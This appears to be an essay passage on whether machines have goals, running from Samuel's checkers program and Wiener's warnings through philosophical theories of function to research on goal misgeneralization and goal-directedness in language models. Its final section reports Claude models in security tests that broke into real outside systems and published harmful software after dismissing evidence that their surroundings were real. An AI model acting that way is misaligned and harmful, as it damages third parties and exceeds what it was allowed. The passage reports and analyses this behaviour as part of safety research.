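The coffee robot is imaginary, but in the 1950s Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, wrote a real checkers (draughts) program whose goals can be traced almost line by line. In 1959 he reported that a computer could learn, in eight or ten hours of practice, to play better than the person who programmed it. The following year he and Wiener argued in *Science* about what this meant.

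### How the program chose a move

Samuel explained in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* that he picked checkers because it has simple rules and a definite aim, yet nobody knew a method that guaranteed even a draw. A computer that considered three billion moves a second would need about 10²¹ centuries to explore every possible game. The program therefore usually looked only three moves ahead, and further if a capture was pending.

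The checkers program scored each position it reached when looking ahead, then worked backwards, assuming that its opponent would always choose the position with the lowest score. Suppose one move lets the opponent choose between positions worth 15 and −5, and another between positions worth 3 and 7. The first move is worth −5 and the second is worth 3, so the program plays the second, even though the first could lead to the best position.

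The score was a weighted sum of measures such as the advantage in pieces, mobility (freedom to move) and control of the centre. If the program was one piece ahead, had three more moves available than its opponent and held two fewer central squares, the sum might be:

score = (20 × 1) + (4 × 3) + (1 × −2) = 30

A player loses at checkers when he cannot move, but that point is usually too many moves ahead for the program's search to reach. Samuel called the measures intermediate goals because progress on them tends to lead to a win.

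In an early version of the program, scoring positions was not enough to pick the best move. With two kings against one, every available move led to a position scored as winning, so the scores did not favor the move that won the game. Samuel gave the program what he called a sense of direction by reducing each position's score slightly for every move needed to reach it. A near win then scored higher than a distant one.

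### How it learned

Samuel supplied 38 measures besides the piece advantage, and the program used 16 of them at a time. He did not tell the program how much each one mattered, or even whether a high value was good or bad.

The program learned by comparing its scores. Suppose it scores a position at 30, and after its next move the look-ahead gives 38. Samuel took this as a sign that 30 had been too low, so the measures that had counted in the program's favour deserved more weight. Mobility would gain in this case, and control of the centre would lose. For each measure the program kept a running figure, C, which recorded how well the measure had predicted the direction of such changes:

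new C = old C + (±1 − old C) / N

The program used +1 when the measure had predicted correctly and −1 when it had not. N started at 16 and rose with experience to at most 256, so later results moved C less. With C at 0.5 and N at 32, a correct prediction raises C to about 0.52 and a wrong one lowers it to about 0.45. The program gave the best predictors the largest weights and eventually replaced the worst with measures from the reserve list.

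The program practised by playing against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its weights after every move, while Beta kept the same ones for a whole game. If Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's weights. If Alpha lost too often, usually three times, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero so that Alpha would not stay stuck with weights that played badly.

In the first 28 games Alpha won 16 and lost 12. Some fairly good amateurs who played the program during this series found it "tricky but beatable". Its learning was erratic, and at least 20 different measures held the top place at one time or another. Samuel had already fixed one fault, which came from comparing scores computed with different weights. He likened it to the oscillation that a long delay causes in a feedback loop, the same fault that Wiener had described in ships' steering engines. After further changes,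 including bringing in new measures less often, Alpha won 18 of another 28 games, lost four and drew six. Samuel warned that the two sets of results were not strictly comparable, partly because a programming error had stopped Beta from adopting Alpha's weights some of the time.

The program never reached master level. Samuel's 1967 paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, reported that a much improved version still could not outplay the best human players. But the program had won a famous game against Robert Nealey, a strong player, and according to the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, that win left the false impression that checkers was solved. A team at that university did solve it in 2007, by proving that perfect play on both sides leads to a draw.

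Samuel fixed one part of the score himself instead of letting the program learn it. This term, the piece advantage, always counted having more pieces than the opponent as good. If he had reversed its sign, the program would have played "give-away" checkers, in which a player tries to lose pieces, and practice would have made it better at losing them. Samuel called the piece-advantage term "one of the instructions to the machine defining its task".

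The learning procedure rewarded measures that made the present score agree with later ones. Samuel pointed out that the fixed term for piece advantage also kept the program from achieving perfect agreement by counting the squares on the board, whose number never changes. Without that term, the program might have met the standard he had written into it and learned nothing about checkers.

### Wiener's warning and Samuel's reply

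Wiener gave his side of the argument in a lecture in Chicago in December 1959, which *Science* printed the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). He attacked the common belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. His main example was checkers programs that learned. They could beat their programmers, and people who had played them found their tactics original. He concluded that they "escape from the completely effective control" of their makers.

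Wiener argued that people control machines by feedback, noticing what a machine does and correcting it, and that this fails if the machine works faster than they can follow. It can fail even if the machine does not want to escape. He compared people in this position to patients with tabes dorsalis, who fall for lack of feedback although their muscles are sound. An off switch is little use if the operator does not know in time that he should press it.

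Wiener's other point was that a machine may do what people asked for instead of what they wanted. If a bottle factory runs on a program for maximum output, unsold bottles may bankrupt its owner before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. A machine that learned strategy from war games might sacrifice the country's survival to win on points if the scoring rules left survival out. Wiener therefore advised people to check that "the purpose put into the machine" was the one they wanted.

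In 1943 Wiener and his co-authors had called a torpedo "intrinsically purposeful", but here he wrote of a purpose that people put into a machine. Jonas could have accepted this later wording.

According to Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist*, the press presented Wiener as a better-educated Samuel Butler, the Victorian writer who had predicted that machines might take control of mankind. Arthur Samuel answered Wiener in *Science* that September. In passages collected in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine is not a genie and "does not possess a will", and that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by rules the programmer set. He also argued that, barring a malfunction, a machine's output contains nothing that was not put into it.

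Samuel's own program shows that "put in" can mean two things. Samuel was right that he had, in one sense, put in its final weights, because they followed from his instructions and the moves of the games, much as 437 follows from 19 times 23. But Wiener was right that Samuel could not foresee them. If he had been able to write them down beforehand, he would not have needed a program that learned.

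The two men could therefore both be right about the bottle factory. Its machinery has no will, and it ruins the owner by carrying out his instruction. Halpern's position in *No Ghost in the Machine* is close to Samuel's. He starts from Ada Lovelace's 1843 remark that Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a planned mechanical computer, could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". But Halpern adds that a robot carries out its instructions exactly, even when the result is not what people want, which is what worried Wiener.

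Samuel ended by arguing that anyone who disagreed with him must either believe in magic or think that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines. But someone can think that people are machines of a kind and that their wills are real. Wiener and his co-authors had called a person's purpose a physiological fact, which makes it both mechanical and real. Samuel's argument works against anyone who thinks the checkers program had a will, but it does not show that no machine could have one.

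In comments he drafted for an editor in 1981, Samuel still called Wiener's fears "largely unjustified" and his later concern with automation almost paranoid (Samuel, 1981). He preferred a 1952 article in which Wiener had written that the danger of machines was not an independent will but "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". Samuel thought this was still true. Wiener still held this view in 1960, since the bottle factory embodies its owner's shortcomings, but he had added that such shortcomings could do great damage before anybody noticed them.

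### Mayr's genetic program

Samuel traced his program's apparent intentions to a programmer. The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr used the idea of a program to explain how organisms can have goals without a programmer.

Mayr argued in 1974 that feedback helps a system reach a goal precisely but never sets the goal. The naval officer who fires a torpedo chooses its target, and the person who sets a thermostat chooses the temperature of the house. Mayr thought that in an organism, a genetic program sets the goal. Over many generations, natural selection has built up instructions in the DNA that guide each individual's growth and behaviour.

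He called such behaviour teleonomic, a word the biologist Colin Pittendrigh introduced in 1958. In the definition Nahas quotes, a teleonomic process "owes its goal-directedness to the operation of a program". A salmon's return to the stream where it hatched is an example. The program exists before the salmon sets out, so the journey does not require the future to act on the present. Mayr (1992), in *The Idea of Teleology*, complained that philosophers who still raised that worry had failed to apply the concept of a program.

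Mayr also distinguished closed programs, whose instructions the genes fix completely, from open ones, which experience can modify. The salmon's program is partly open, since a young fish learns the smell of its home stream. Samuel's program would be open too, because Samuel fixed the rules of learning and the value of pieces, but the program learned the weights by playing.

Ernest Nagel objected that the program view counts too much as goal-directed. A tap below the knee makes the leg kick, and this reflex is as programmed as anything else the nervous system does, but the kick does not seem to have a goal. He also objected that nobody can see the program, so people must judge what a process is directed at in some other way. Okasha finds this second objection weak, because how people recognise a goal-directed process is a different question from what makes it one. But he finds the idea of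 a genetic program questionable.

Nahas's deeper objection is to what he calls Mayr's "artifact model", which explains organisms by comparing them with things people make. People write programs to get something done, so a program's purpose is extrinsic, like a knife's. If an organism has goals only in the way a program does, its goals should belong to whoever wrote its program, but nobody wrote it.

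Mayr could reply that natural selection produced the program without having any aims. But then the word "program" no longer explains why the outcome is a goal. The inherited mutation that causes Huntington's disease leads to the breakdown of nerve cells about as reliably as other genes lead to the growth of an eye. Both outcomes follow from the DNA, yet no biologist would call the disease a goal of the organism. Mayr can exclude it only by pointing out that natural selection favoured the genes for eyes because eyes helped animals to see, whereas the destruction of nerve cells did not lead selection to favour the mutation. The history of selection then explains why growing an eye is a goal, and the program only carries the result of that selection.

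### What a thing was kept for

Several philosophers based a theory of functions on this kind of history. In 1973 Larry Wright proposed that the function of X is Z if two conditions hold:

1. X is there because it does Z.
2. Z is a result of X's being there.

The heart's function, for example, is to pump blood, because that is why animals have hearts. The definition also fits artifacts. A knife's function is to cut, because that is why it is in the drawer.

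Christopher Boorse found a counterexample to Wright's definition in 1976. A hose in a laboratory cracks and leaks poisonous gas, which knocks out the scientist before he can mend it. The leak persists because it knocks people out, so by Wright's definition, knocking people out is its function. Ruth Millikan avoided such cases in 1984 by requiring a history of copying. In her theory, a thing has a function if it descends from earlier things of its kind that were reproduced because of what they did. A crack in a hose has no such ancestors, so it has no function. Her theory also allows a thing to have a function that it usually fails to perform. Nearly every sperm cell dies without reaching an egg, but the function of sperm is still to fertilise eggs, because the few that succeeded are the ones with descendants.

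Samuel's program had a history of this kind. When Alpha won, Beta copied its weights, so weights survived because they had won games. By Millikan's standard, their purpose was to win. Most programs that learn today use a training procedure that adjusts their weights a little at a time, in whatever direction would have earned a higher score. This doesn't require rivals or copying winners, but it still meets Wright's conditions, because the weights have their present values as a result of what they helped the program do.

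Millikan's account can cover it too, through what she called derived functions. A chameleon on a background that no chameleon has ever seen takes on a new pattern. The pattern was not copied from an earlier one, but it has the function of hiding the animal because the mechanism that produced it was selected for producing patterns that hide chameleons. New weights could likewise get their function from the training procedure. But engineers keep using that procedure because it produces programs that do what they want, so the function ultimately comes from the engineers.

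Selection therefore gives a trained program a purpose in the sense of a function, but it does not make that purpose the program's own. Shepherds bred from the dogs that herded best, so a sheepdog's instincts are for herding, which serves the shepherd who owns the sheep. The dog also has its own purposes, such as getting its dinner, and these do not depend on its being useful to the shepherd. In Jonas's terms, the history of selection shows what purpose a thing serves, but not whether it has a purpose of its own.

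A defender might answer that natural selection has no wants, so an animal's purposes can belong only to the animal, whereas Samuel wanted a good game. This explains why the program's goals were Samuel's, but not why the hare's purposes are its own, because a purpose that belongs to nobody else might not belong to the hare either.

The theory also has trouble with accidents. In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and creating, by chance, an exact double of himself. The double has no ancestors, so in Millikan's theory its heart has no function. One can accept this, just as one can accept that a naturally sharp stone is not for cutting. But a thirsty double would surely want a drink. If so, having a purpose does not require a history of selection.

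### The coin at the end of the level

Training can also leave a program pursuing something other than what its trainers rewarded. The best-known demonstration is *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Lauro Langosco and colleagues. In reinforcement learning, a program receives a numerical reward for certain results, and training makes the behaviour that led to them more likely.

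They used CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs from left to right, jumping over pits and avoiding enemies, and earns a reward by touching a coin. They trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels. The coin was always at the far right end of the level, and the agent became good at getting it. They then put the coin in random places. The agent still jumped the pits and dodged the enemies, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

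In another of their games, the agent earned its reward by opening chests, each of which used up a key. Chests greatly outnumbered keys in training, so picking up another key always helped. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent kept collecting keys it had no use for.

The CoinRun researchers wanted the agent to get the coin and rewarded it for doing so, which avoided the bottle-factory owner's mistake. But in every training level, getting the coin and running to the end earned the same reward. When the researchers put the coin in a random place in as few as about 2 per cent of the training levels, the agent missed it much less often.

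On the selection account, the purpose of the agent's running was to get the coin. The philosopher Elliott Sober described a toy in which balls of different sizes fall through holes, and only the smallest, which happen to be green, reach the bottom. The toy selects green balls, but it selects them for being small. Similarly, training selected an agent that runs to the end, but it did so because running got the agent the coin, which produced the reward. The agent that runs past a coin is therefore malfunctioning, like a frog that snaps at a lead pellet.

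But this describes the trainers' purpose better than the agent's behaviour. An observer would predict the agent far better by supposing that it was heading for the end of the level. As with Wright's plankton, the behaviour's function differed from its goal, and here the agent missed its reward as a result.

In 2022, Rohin Shah and colleagues described the same pattern in an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and learned to do so by following an expert. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent still followed it and was penalised repeatedly.

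An agent's movements alone don't show whether "the end of the level" is its goal or only an observer's summary, the difficulty that Scheffler's cat raised. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Ulisse Mini and colleagues looked inside a related program. Langosco's group had trained it to steer a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese that always lay near the top right corner. In new mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, depending on the layout. Mini's group found eleven channels in the network that tracked where the cheese was. By changing the values in these channels, they could often send the mouse towards a place with no cheese.

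This is good evidence that the program contained something like a representation of a goal, as Adams had proposed for goal-directed systems in general. It contained more than one such representation, and which one guided the mouse varied from maze to maze.

Nobody chose the corner as the mouse's goal or the end of the level as the runner's, but that does not make these goals the programs' own. A torpedo that follows the wrong ship does not acquire a purpose merely by failing to serve the navy's. Nor is the runner better off for reaching the end of a level. Its trainers could move the coin and retrain it to pursue a different goal, and it would lose nothing it needed.

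## A thermostat: is having a goal only a way of being described?

Some philosophers and computer scientists would say that the CoinRun agent has the goal of reaching the end of the level simply because that description predicts what it does. They see no further question about whether the goal is really its own. Their standard example is a thermostat.

### McCarthy's thermostat

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), the computer scientist John McCarthy asked when people may describe a machine as believing or wanting something. He called such a description legitimate if it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful if it helps someone understand, predict or repair the machine.

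McCarthy ascribed only three possible beliefs to a simple thermostat (that the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. He admitted that engineers understand thermostats perfectly well without mentioning beliefs or goals, and that he meant the example partly as a provocation. But the description fits thermostats in general, however they measure temperature.

He also used it on the heating in his own house. When it got too hot upstairs, he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat wrongly believed the rooms were cold, or the furnace thermostat wrongly believed the water was. Neither did. A valve had stuck, so a controller's attempt to shut off the hot water had failed. Talk of beliefs and attempts helped him list the possible faults without tracing any wires.

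McCarthy set limits on describing machines as having beliefs and goals. The beliefs should be consistent and change sensibly with what the machine detects, and the machine should do what it believes will achieve its goals. The description should also use as few beliefs as possible, so it should ascribe none to a stone that just lies there. Complexity alone is not enough to justify such a description, since McCarthy found it hard to ascribe beliefs or goals to a car.

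McCarthy's test of legitimacy is harder to pass than he allowed. A woman who believes that the room is too cold may close the window, put on a jumper or complain, but if a thermostat "believes" it, we can expect only that the heating will come on. McCarthy conceded that the thermostat does not understand the concept of "too cold". Saying that a thermostat has this belief therefore gives us only a small part of the information we get from saying the same of a person.

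### The intentional stance

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett developed a general theory of such descriptions. He distinguished three ways of predicting what a chess computer will do. In the physical stance, one calculates the currents in its circuits. In the design stance, one works out what its program will make it do. In the intentional stance, the only one a human opponent has time for, one assumes that the computer wants to win and will choose the best move it can find.

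In *True Believers*, Dennett held that a system has beliefs and goals if the intentional stance reliably predicts its behaviour. He thought this was an objective matter, although only someone who takes the stance can see it. He meant this as a middle position between the view that having a belief is like having a virus, an objective fact about a person's insides, and the view that it is like having style, which depends partly on who is judging.

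Dennett imagined Martians who can predict people's movements by physics alone. A woman answers the telephone and learns that her husband will be home within an hour with his boss and a bottle of wine. A human listener predicts that a car will arrive and two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. A Martian makes the same prediction, but only by calculating every turn of the steering wheel, and cannot see how the human did it so easily. Lancaster University's *The intentional stance* quotes a passage in which Dennett wrote that some patterns in human affairs persist through physical variations, and that people describe these patterns in terms of beliefs and desires.

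Jonas had also imagined an observer who knows only physics. He thought this observer would miss the inner life of a fox, whereas Dennett thought the Martian would miss a pattern in behaviour. Dennett's claim is easier to defend, because others can check whether a prediction succeeds, but it leaves open whether such an observer would miss something else as well.

The thermostat has very little of this pattern. Dennett pointed out that the same device could regulate the level of a tank or the speed of a car, so nothing in it ties its states to warmth. He then imagined adding an eye that can recognise shivering people, and enough geography to infer that Winnipeg is cold in December. Each addition leaves fewer other jobs the device could do. Dennett thought the device doesn't suddenly begin to have real beliefs at any point in this series.

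In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Jonathan Bennett required more than successful prediction before attributing a goal to something. One mechanical explanation covers everything a thermostat does, so saying that it wants the room to be at 65 degrees Fahrenheit adds nothing. An animal seeks food in many ways and in response to many signals. No single chemical explanation covers just these cases, but "it wants food and does what it thinks will get it" shows what they have in common. This test excludes the thermostat but leaves open whether a more versatile machine could have goals.

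### Searle on derived aims

The philosopher John Searle thought McCarthy's claim that a thermostat has beliefs was absurd. Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) quotes Searle's account of asking McCarthy what his thermostat believed and hearing the three beliefs listed. Searle held that the study of the mind begins from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats do not, so a theory that implies otherwise must be false.

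Searle based his position on intentionality, the property of being about something, as a belief can be about a room or a wish about a drink. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he imagined a man who answers questions in Chinese by following a program's rules, without understanding the language. He concluded that running a program cannot be enough for intentionality, and that a machine would need causal powers equal to those of a brain. In his view, a thermostat's intentionality is derived. Like ink on a page, the setting on its dial means 20 degrees only because people read it that way.

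This resembles Jonas's distinction between serving a purpose and having one, but Searle based the difference on the brain and Jonas based it on metabolism. A bacterium has a metabolism but no brain, so it has purposes on Jonas's account but no original intentionality on Searle's.

Dennett replied that nobody has original intentionality. He wrote that the idea makes people "Unmeant Meaners", like Aristotle's Unmoved Mover. In *Evolution, Error, and Intentionality* (1987), he imagined someone who wants to sleep in a capsule until the twenty-fifth century and builds a robot to protect it. The robot can find energy, avoid danger and make plans its builder could not foresee. Searle would say that the robot's aims derive from its builder's. Dennett argued that, if so, people's aims derive from natural selection, which built human bodies as what the biologist Richard Dawkins called "survival machines"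 for genes.

Searle could answer, as with Samuel's checkers program, that the builder wants something but natural selection does not, so natural selection has no aims to pass on. If all aims are derived, it is also unclear where the first ones came from. Dennett thought they came from simpler and simpler systems, whose aims deserve the name less and less, down to molecules that merely copy themselves. His argument shows that being built for something does not by itself prevent a thing from having aims of its own, but it does not show that the thermostat has any.

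### Turning the stance into a probability

If having a goal means being predictable in a certain way, researchers can measure it. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) compared describing a system as a "device", which follows a rule that turns inputs into outputs, with describing it as an "agent", which chooses outputs to achieve a goal. They gave the two kinds of description even odds, then used Bayes' rule to update those odds based on how well each predicted the system's behavior.

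A small example shows how this works. Suppose an object on a grid can move in four directions, only one of which takes it closer to a light, and it moves closer ten times out of ten. Random motion would do this with probability 0.25¹⁰, about one in a million. A goal-seeker that makes the correct move 97 per cent of the time would do it with probability 0.97¹⁰, or about 0.74. The ratio is:

(0.97 / 0.25)¹⁰ ≈ 773,000

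The figure of 773,000 compares a goal only with random motion. The object may instead be a steel ball pulled by a magnet behind the light. If bumps in the surface send the ball the wrong way 3 per cent of the time, this explanation also gives the ten moves a probability of 0.74. An observer who thought a goal and a magnet equally likely before the moves should still think so afterwards, and ten thousand more moves of the same kind would not change that.

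Orseau and colleagues used a stronger rival than random motion. Their object moved around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons, and the possible goals were to reach one of the balloons. A device chose each move from its last move and what lay in front of it. The likelihoods they reported give these odds:

| Path | Better description | Odds in its favour |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 250 million to 1 |
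| Going straight to a balloon | Agent | About 940 to 1 |
| Reaching a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | Agent | About 98,000 to 1 |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | Device | About 12 to 1 |

Even with the indirect route, the calculation still favoured a goal, because the balloon was hard to reach and a simple rule would rarely get there. In another run, the object headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. The calculation strongly favoured an agent if it allowed for changes of goal, but a device if it assumed a single goal throughout. The result therefore depended on which agents the researchers had thought to include.

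The thermostat falls near the middle because, as Orseau and colleagues noted, the rule "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating" is about as simple as the goal "keep the temperature close to the setting". But "it wants to win" is a far shorter description of a program that plays the board game Go than a list of its millions of weights.

### Changing what actions do

An experimenter can learn more about the object on the grid by interfering with it:

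- If she moves the magnet and leaves the light where it is, a steel ball follows the magnet.
- If she puts a wall in the way, the ball stays pressed against it, while a goal-seeker may go round. But a device with the rule "turn right at a wall" may also get round.
- If the object has a motor, she can reverse its controls so that the signal for left moves it right. A fixed rule will now take it away from the light for good, but a goal-seeker that can learn will recover.

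The ball has no controls to reverse, because it is moved by a force and not steered by a message, to use Jonas's distinction.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) bases its definition of an agent on this last kind of intervention. An agent is a system that would change how it acts if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water perfectly, but it is not an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

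Their main example is a mouse on ice, with cheese on the right nine times in ten and otherwise on the left. The mouse moves the way it intends three times in four and otherwise slips the opposite way. Heading right gets the cheese with probability (0.75 × 0.9) + (0.25 × 0.1) = 0.7, and heading left gets it with probability 0.3. If the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse slips three times in four, the two probabilities swap. A mouse that then learns to head left, away from where the cheese probably is, is clearly not following the smell.

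The thermostat fails this test. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will turn on the cooler in a cold room and leave it on. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the swap. Kenton and colleagues therefore say that the thermostat alone is not an agent, but that the thermostat and the process that created it together are one. They say the same of most programs trained by reinforcement learning, once training has fixed their weights.

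Jonas would have agreed about the thermostat, but the test does not separate organisms from machines as he did. Ashby's homeostat passes because it found new settings when Ashby reversed a connection, although it had no needs. Some animal behaviour fails, as when the neurobiologist Roger Sperry surgically rotated frogs' eyes in the 1940s and the frogs struck in the wrong direction at flies and never learned to correct their aim. Kenton and colleagues could treat the frog's strike like the thermostat's switch and include evolution in the agent. But the frog seems to want the fly whether or not it can relearn how to catch it.

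### Measuring degrees of goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replaced the choice between agent and device with a score. They supposed that a system pursues some goal with a degree of skill, and made no other assumption about how it behaves. They then asked how much better this predicts its choices than random guessing does:

score = average of [ln(probability the model gives to the actual choice) − ln(probability under random choice)]

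The researchers adjust the assumed skill to give the highest score. Suppose a mouse can go left or right and goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The best model gives that choice a probability of 0.8, so the average logarithm is (0.8 × ln 0.8) + (0.2 × ln 0.2) = −0.50. For random guessing it is ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because its choices are just as predictable from where the cheese is.

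They tested the measure on a simulated grid of 4 by 10 squares, where a program had to reach a corner without being blown off a cliff. The score fell towards zero as they made more of the program's moves random. Even when the program played perfectly, the score fell as they enlarged the target from one square to as many as four along each edge, because hitting a larger target is weaker evidence of aiming at it.

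A score also depends on what the researchers choose to measure. If they treat a system's own actions as its goal, any system that acts predictably gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues therefore warn that measuring a language model against the text it produces would reveal little. If researchers overlook the real goal, the score may be misleadingly low.

### Tests on language models

A system can also fail because it lacks the ability to succeed. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate ability from effort. They measured what a model could do on small tasks, calculated how well it would do on a larger task if it used those abilities fully, and compared this with what it did:

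goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

In one task, a model had to build the tallest tower it could from two blocks. The blocks were between 5 and 10 centimetres high, so a tower of two random blocks would average 15. A model that measured well enough to reach 17 centimetres on average but reached only 16 would score (16 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.5.

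Each measurement had a typical error of 10 per cent, so one measurement of a 10-centimetre block was typically off by about a centimetre, and the average of 25 by about two millimetres. The researchers told the models that they could measure repeatedly. They tested eight models, all since superseded, 30 times on each task with three, four and five blocks. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and then built a poor pair of towers.

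Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something stable about them. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but not to the level its abilities allowed.

The score measures only how fully a system uses its abilities for the task in its instructions, which is different from showing that it has a goal of its own. A thermostat that always switched correctly would presumably score 1, higher than most of the models. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may also have trained the models to keep their answers short, so a model that stops measuring may be serving that aim instead.

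In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues also looked inside a model. They had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B navigate grids written as text. When it needed a key to open a door, it succeeded in all 100 runs. When they removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, rather like the earlier agent that hoarded keys.

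They then trained a small network to work out from the model's internal activity what the model represented in each square. The resulting map was correct for about 70 to 75 per cent of squares. On average, about 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on this map. Such moves look more like the result of a mistaken belief than the lack of a goal. But altering the activity in individual layers did not change the model's choices, so the researchers have not shown that the map guides its moves.

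### Whether agency depends on the observer

These methods all require choices by the researcher. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, concluded that nobody can say whether a system is an agent except relative to a set of such choices, which they call a reference frame. They considered four conditions for agency:

- A system needs a boundary, but an observer can draw it in different places. The physicist Niels Bohr asked whether a stick belongs to the person feeling his way with it.
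- It must be the source of its actions, but this depends on which causes the observer includes.
- It must have a goal, but one could say that a rock has the goal of convincing everybody that it is a rock. Excluding such goals takes a further principle, such as a preference for simple explanations.
- It must adapt, but a fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive in one sense and not in another.

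Even if agency depends on a frame of reference, some answers about it can be better than others. Speed depends on a frame too, but once the frame is fixed, a car either is or is not doing 50 kilometres an hour. Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame for agency.

A follower of Jonas could question the first condition. Abel and colleagues took their conditions largely from a 2009 definition by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde, which requires an agent to produce its own boundary. A biologist can draw a line through the middle of a cell, but the cell's chemistry maintains the membrane, not that line. Abel and colleagues could answer that preferring self-made boundaries is itself a choice of frame. It is, but there is a reason for that choice, and it separates cells from thermostats in the same way for every observer who makes it.

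### What Jonas would object to

Jonas could object that these measures are circular, because a description is useful only to someone who wants to predict or repair something. Defining purposes as useful descriptions therefore leaves the describer's own purpose unexplained. Dennett could reply that another observer can describe the describer in the same way, and that the patterns exist whether or not anyone uses them. MacDermott and colleagues could also reply that their score measures success in prediction, not usefulness to anybody, though people still choose which goals to test.

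He would also object that the scores ignore whether success matters to the system. In the cliff simulation, the system loses ten points for a fall and suffers no other harm. A paralysed man may badly want a drink but cannot move towards the glass, so measuring his movements would reveal no goal. MacDermott and colleagues partly answer this by saying that a lack of evidence for a goal does not show there is none. They and Kenton's group can add that they want to predict what AI systems will do. A coffee robot that hides its off switch endangers its owner even if nothing matters to the robot.

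Jonas's followers could propose testing whether a system falls apart when it is prevented from reaching its supposed goal. A starved bacterium does, but a disconnected thermostat does not. This test would detect need, which none of the existing scores does, but it would miss goals like Galois's.

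## Language-model agents: the dispute over machine agency today

Everitt's group tested language models on stacking blocks in a simulation, where a careless measurement harmed nobody. By 2026 such models were working for hours at a time on real computers, and companies were selling them as "agents". These agents have revived the dispute between Jonas and the cyberneticians, though the writers who take it up often mention neither.

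### How a language model acts

A language model predicts text. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) describe how it works before asking whether it is an agent. The program that runs the model divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model calculates a probability for every token that might come next, and the program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text.

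The model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, start out random. Training compares each prediction with the token that came next and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens. Developers then usually add reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for completing a task or for giving answers that people or other programs rate highly.

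The model still produces only text. Engineers make it act by connecting it to tools and feeding the tools' results back to it. Suppose a woman asks an agent to put the library's Sunday opening hours in her calendar.

1. An ordinary program gives the model her request and a list of tools, such as a search engine and the calendar.
2. The model writes a search request in a fixed format.
3. The program runs the search and adds the result to the text.
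4. The model runs again on the longer text. If the result covers only weekdays, it may write a request for another page. If it includes Sunday, the model writes the calendar entry.
5. The loop ends when the model writes that it has finished, or when it runs out of time.

In the simplest version, the model keeps only this growing text from one step to the next. Barandiaran and Almendros compare the model to Leonard Shelby in the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and guides himself by notes and photographs.

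They also warn that small errors can build up when nobody is there to catch them. If each step succeeds 98 per cent of the time and the agent cannot repair mistakes, it will complete 50 steps only about 36 per cent of the time. It would almost never complete 1,881 steps, the number of actions in one of the runs described below. An agent that makes progress over that many steps has to notice and correct many of its own mistakes, which is close to what the 1943 paper called teleological behaviour.

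The agent can also compare what it finds with a description, an ability that Powers's equations left unexplained. A language model can compare a web page with the words "Sunday opening hours", so it can search for something that does not exist, as the alchemist did.

### Four incidents

In September 2026 Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, published *An Alignment Assessment of Recent Cybersecurity Incidents*. Alignment is how well a model's conduct fits what people want from it. In each incident, a Claude model was taking a security test that required it to find hidden text on a fictional organisation's computer. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error gave it access. Its instructions did not list which systems it was allowed to enter. In seven runs lasting 10 to 34 hours each, four models broke into real systems belonging to outsiders.

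In July, Anthropic described three of the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models often wrote that everything around them was simulated. In September it withdrew that explanation, saying it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said it believed. It now faulted the models for biased reasoning, because they dismissed or misread evidence that the internet was real, and for recklessness, because they were ready to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task.

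Claude Mythos 5 worried Anthropic most. It published harmful software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. Researchers later showed other copies of the model each piece of evidence from the run separately, and the copies judged that 79 per cent of the pieces came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly made that judgement about only around 1 per cent of them.

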